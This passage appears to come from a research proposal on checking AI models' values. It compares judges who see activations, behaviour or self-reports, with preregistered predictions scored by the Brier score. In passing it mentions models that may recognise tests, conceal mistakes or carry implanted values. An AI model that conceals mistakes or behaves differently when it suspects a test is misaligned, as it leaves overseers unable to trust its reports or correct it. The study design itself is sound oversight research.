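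The researchers would fix these predictions before running the later tasks. The tasks would be long and realistic, in several languages and personas, and some would be run after the model had been trained further. A random sample of real use would also be suitable, because a model is less likely to mistake it for a test. People who had not seen the predictions would score the results. AI judges could help, but they should not score models from their own developer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also followed this rule.

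The score would be the average squared error, known as the Brier score:

B = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the model did the thing and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If a model conceals a mistake, a judge who gave this a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09, while one who gave it 0.2 scores 0.64.

The judges who see activations as well as behaviour and self-reports would need to beat those who see only behaviour and self-reports by a margin fixed in advance, perhaps 0.02. If the whole 95 percent interval for the improvement lies above 0.02, activations add useful information. If it lies entirely below 0.02, they don't add enough to matter, and if it includes 0.02, the question remains open. Researchers should treat each model as one case when calculating the interval, because conversations with the same model are not independent tests of the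 method.

For internal readings to count as more reliable, judges who see only activations would also have to be more accurate than judges who see only behaviour and judges who see only self-reports. They should be right more often when the groups disagree, and their advantage should hold for ordinary models as well as those with implanted values. If it appeared only in models with implanted values, the readings might be detecting traces of the implanting.

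Researchers would still judge every method by what models eventually do. A correct reading of a value that affected no action during the study would count as a false alarm, so the follow-up should be as long and varied as they can make it.
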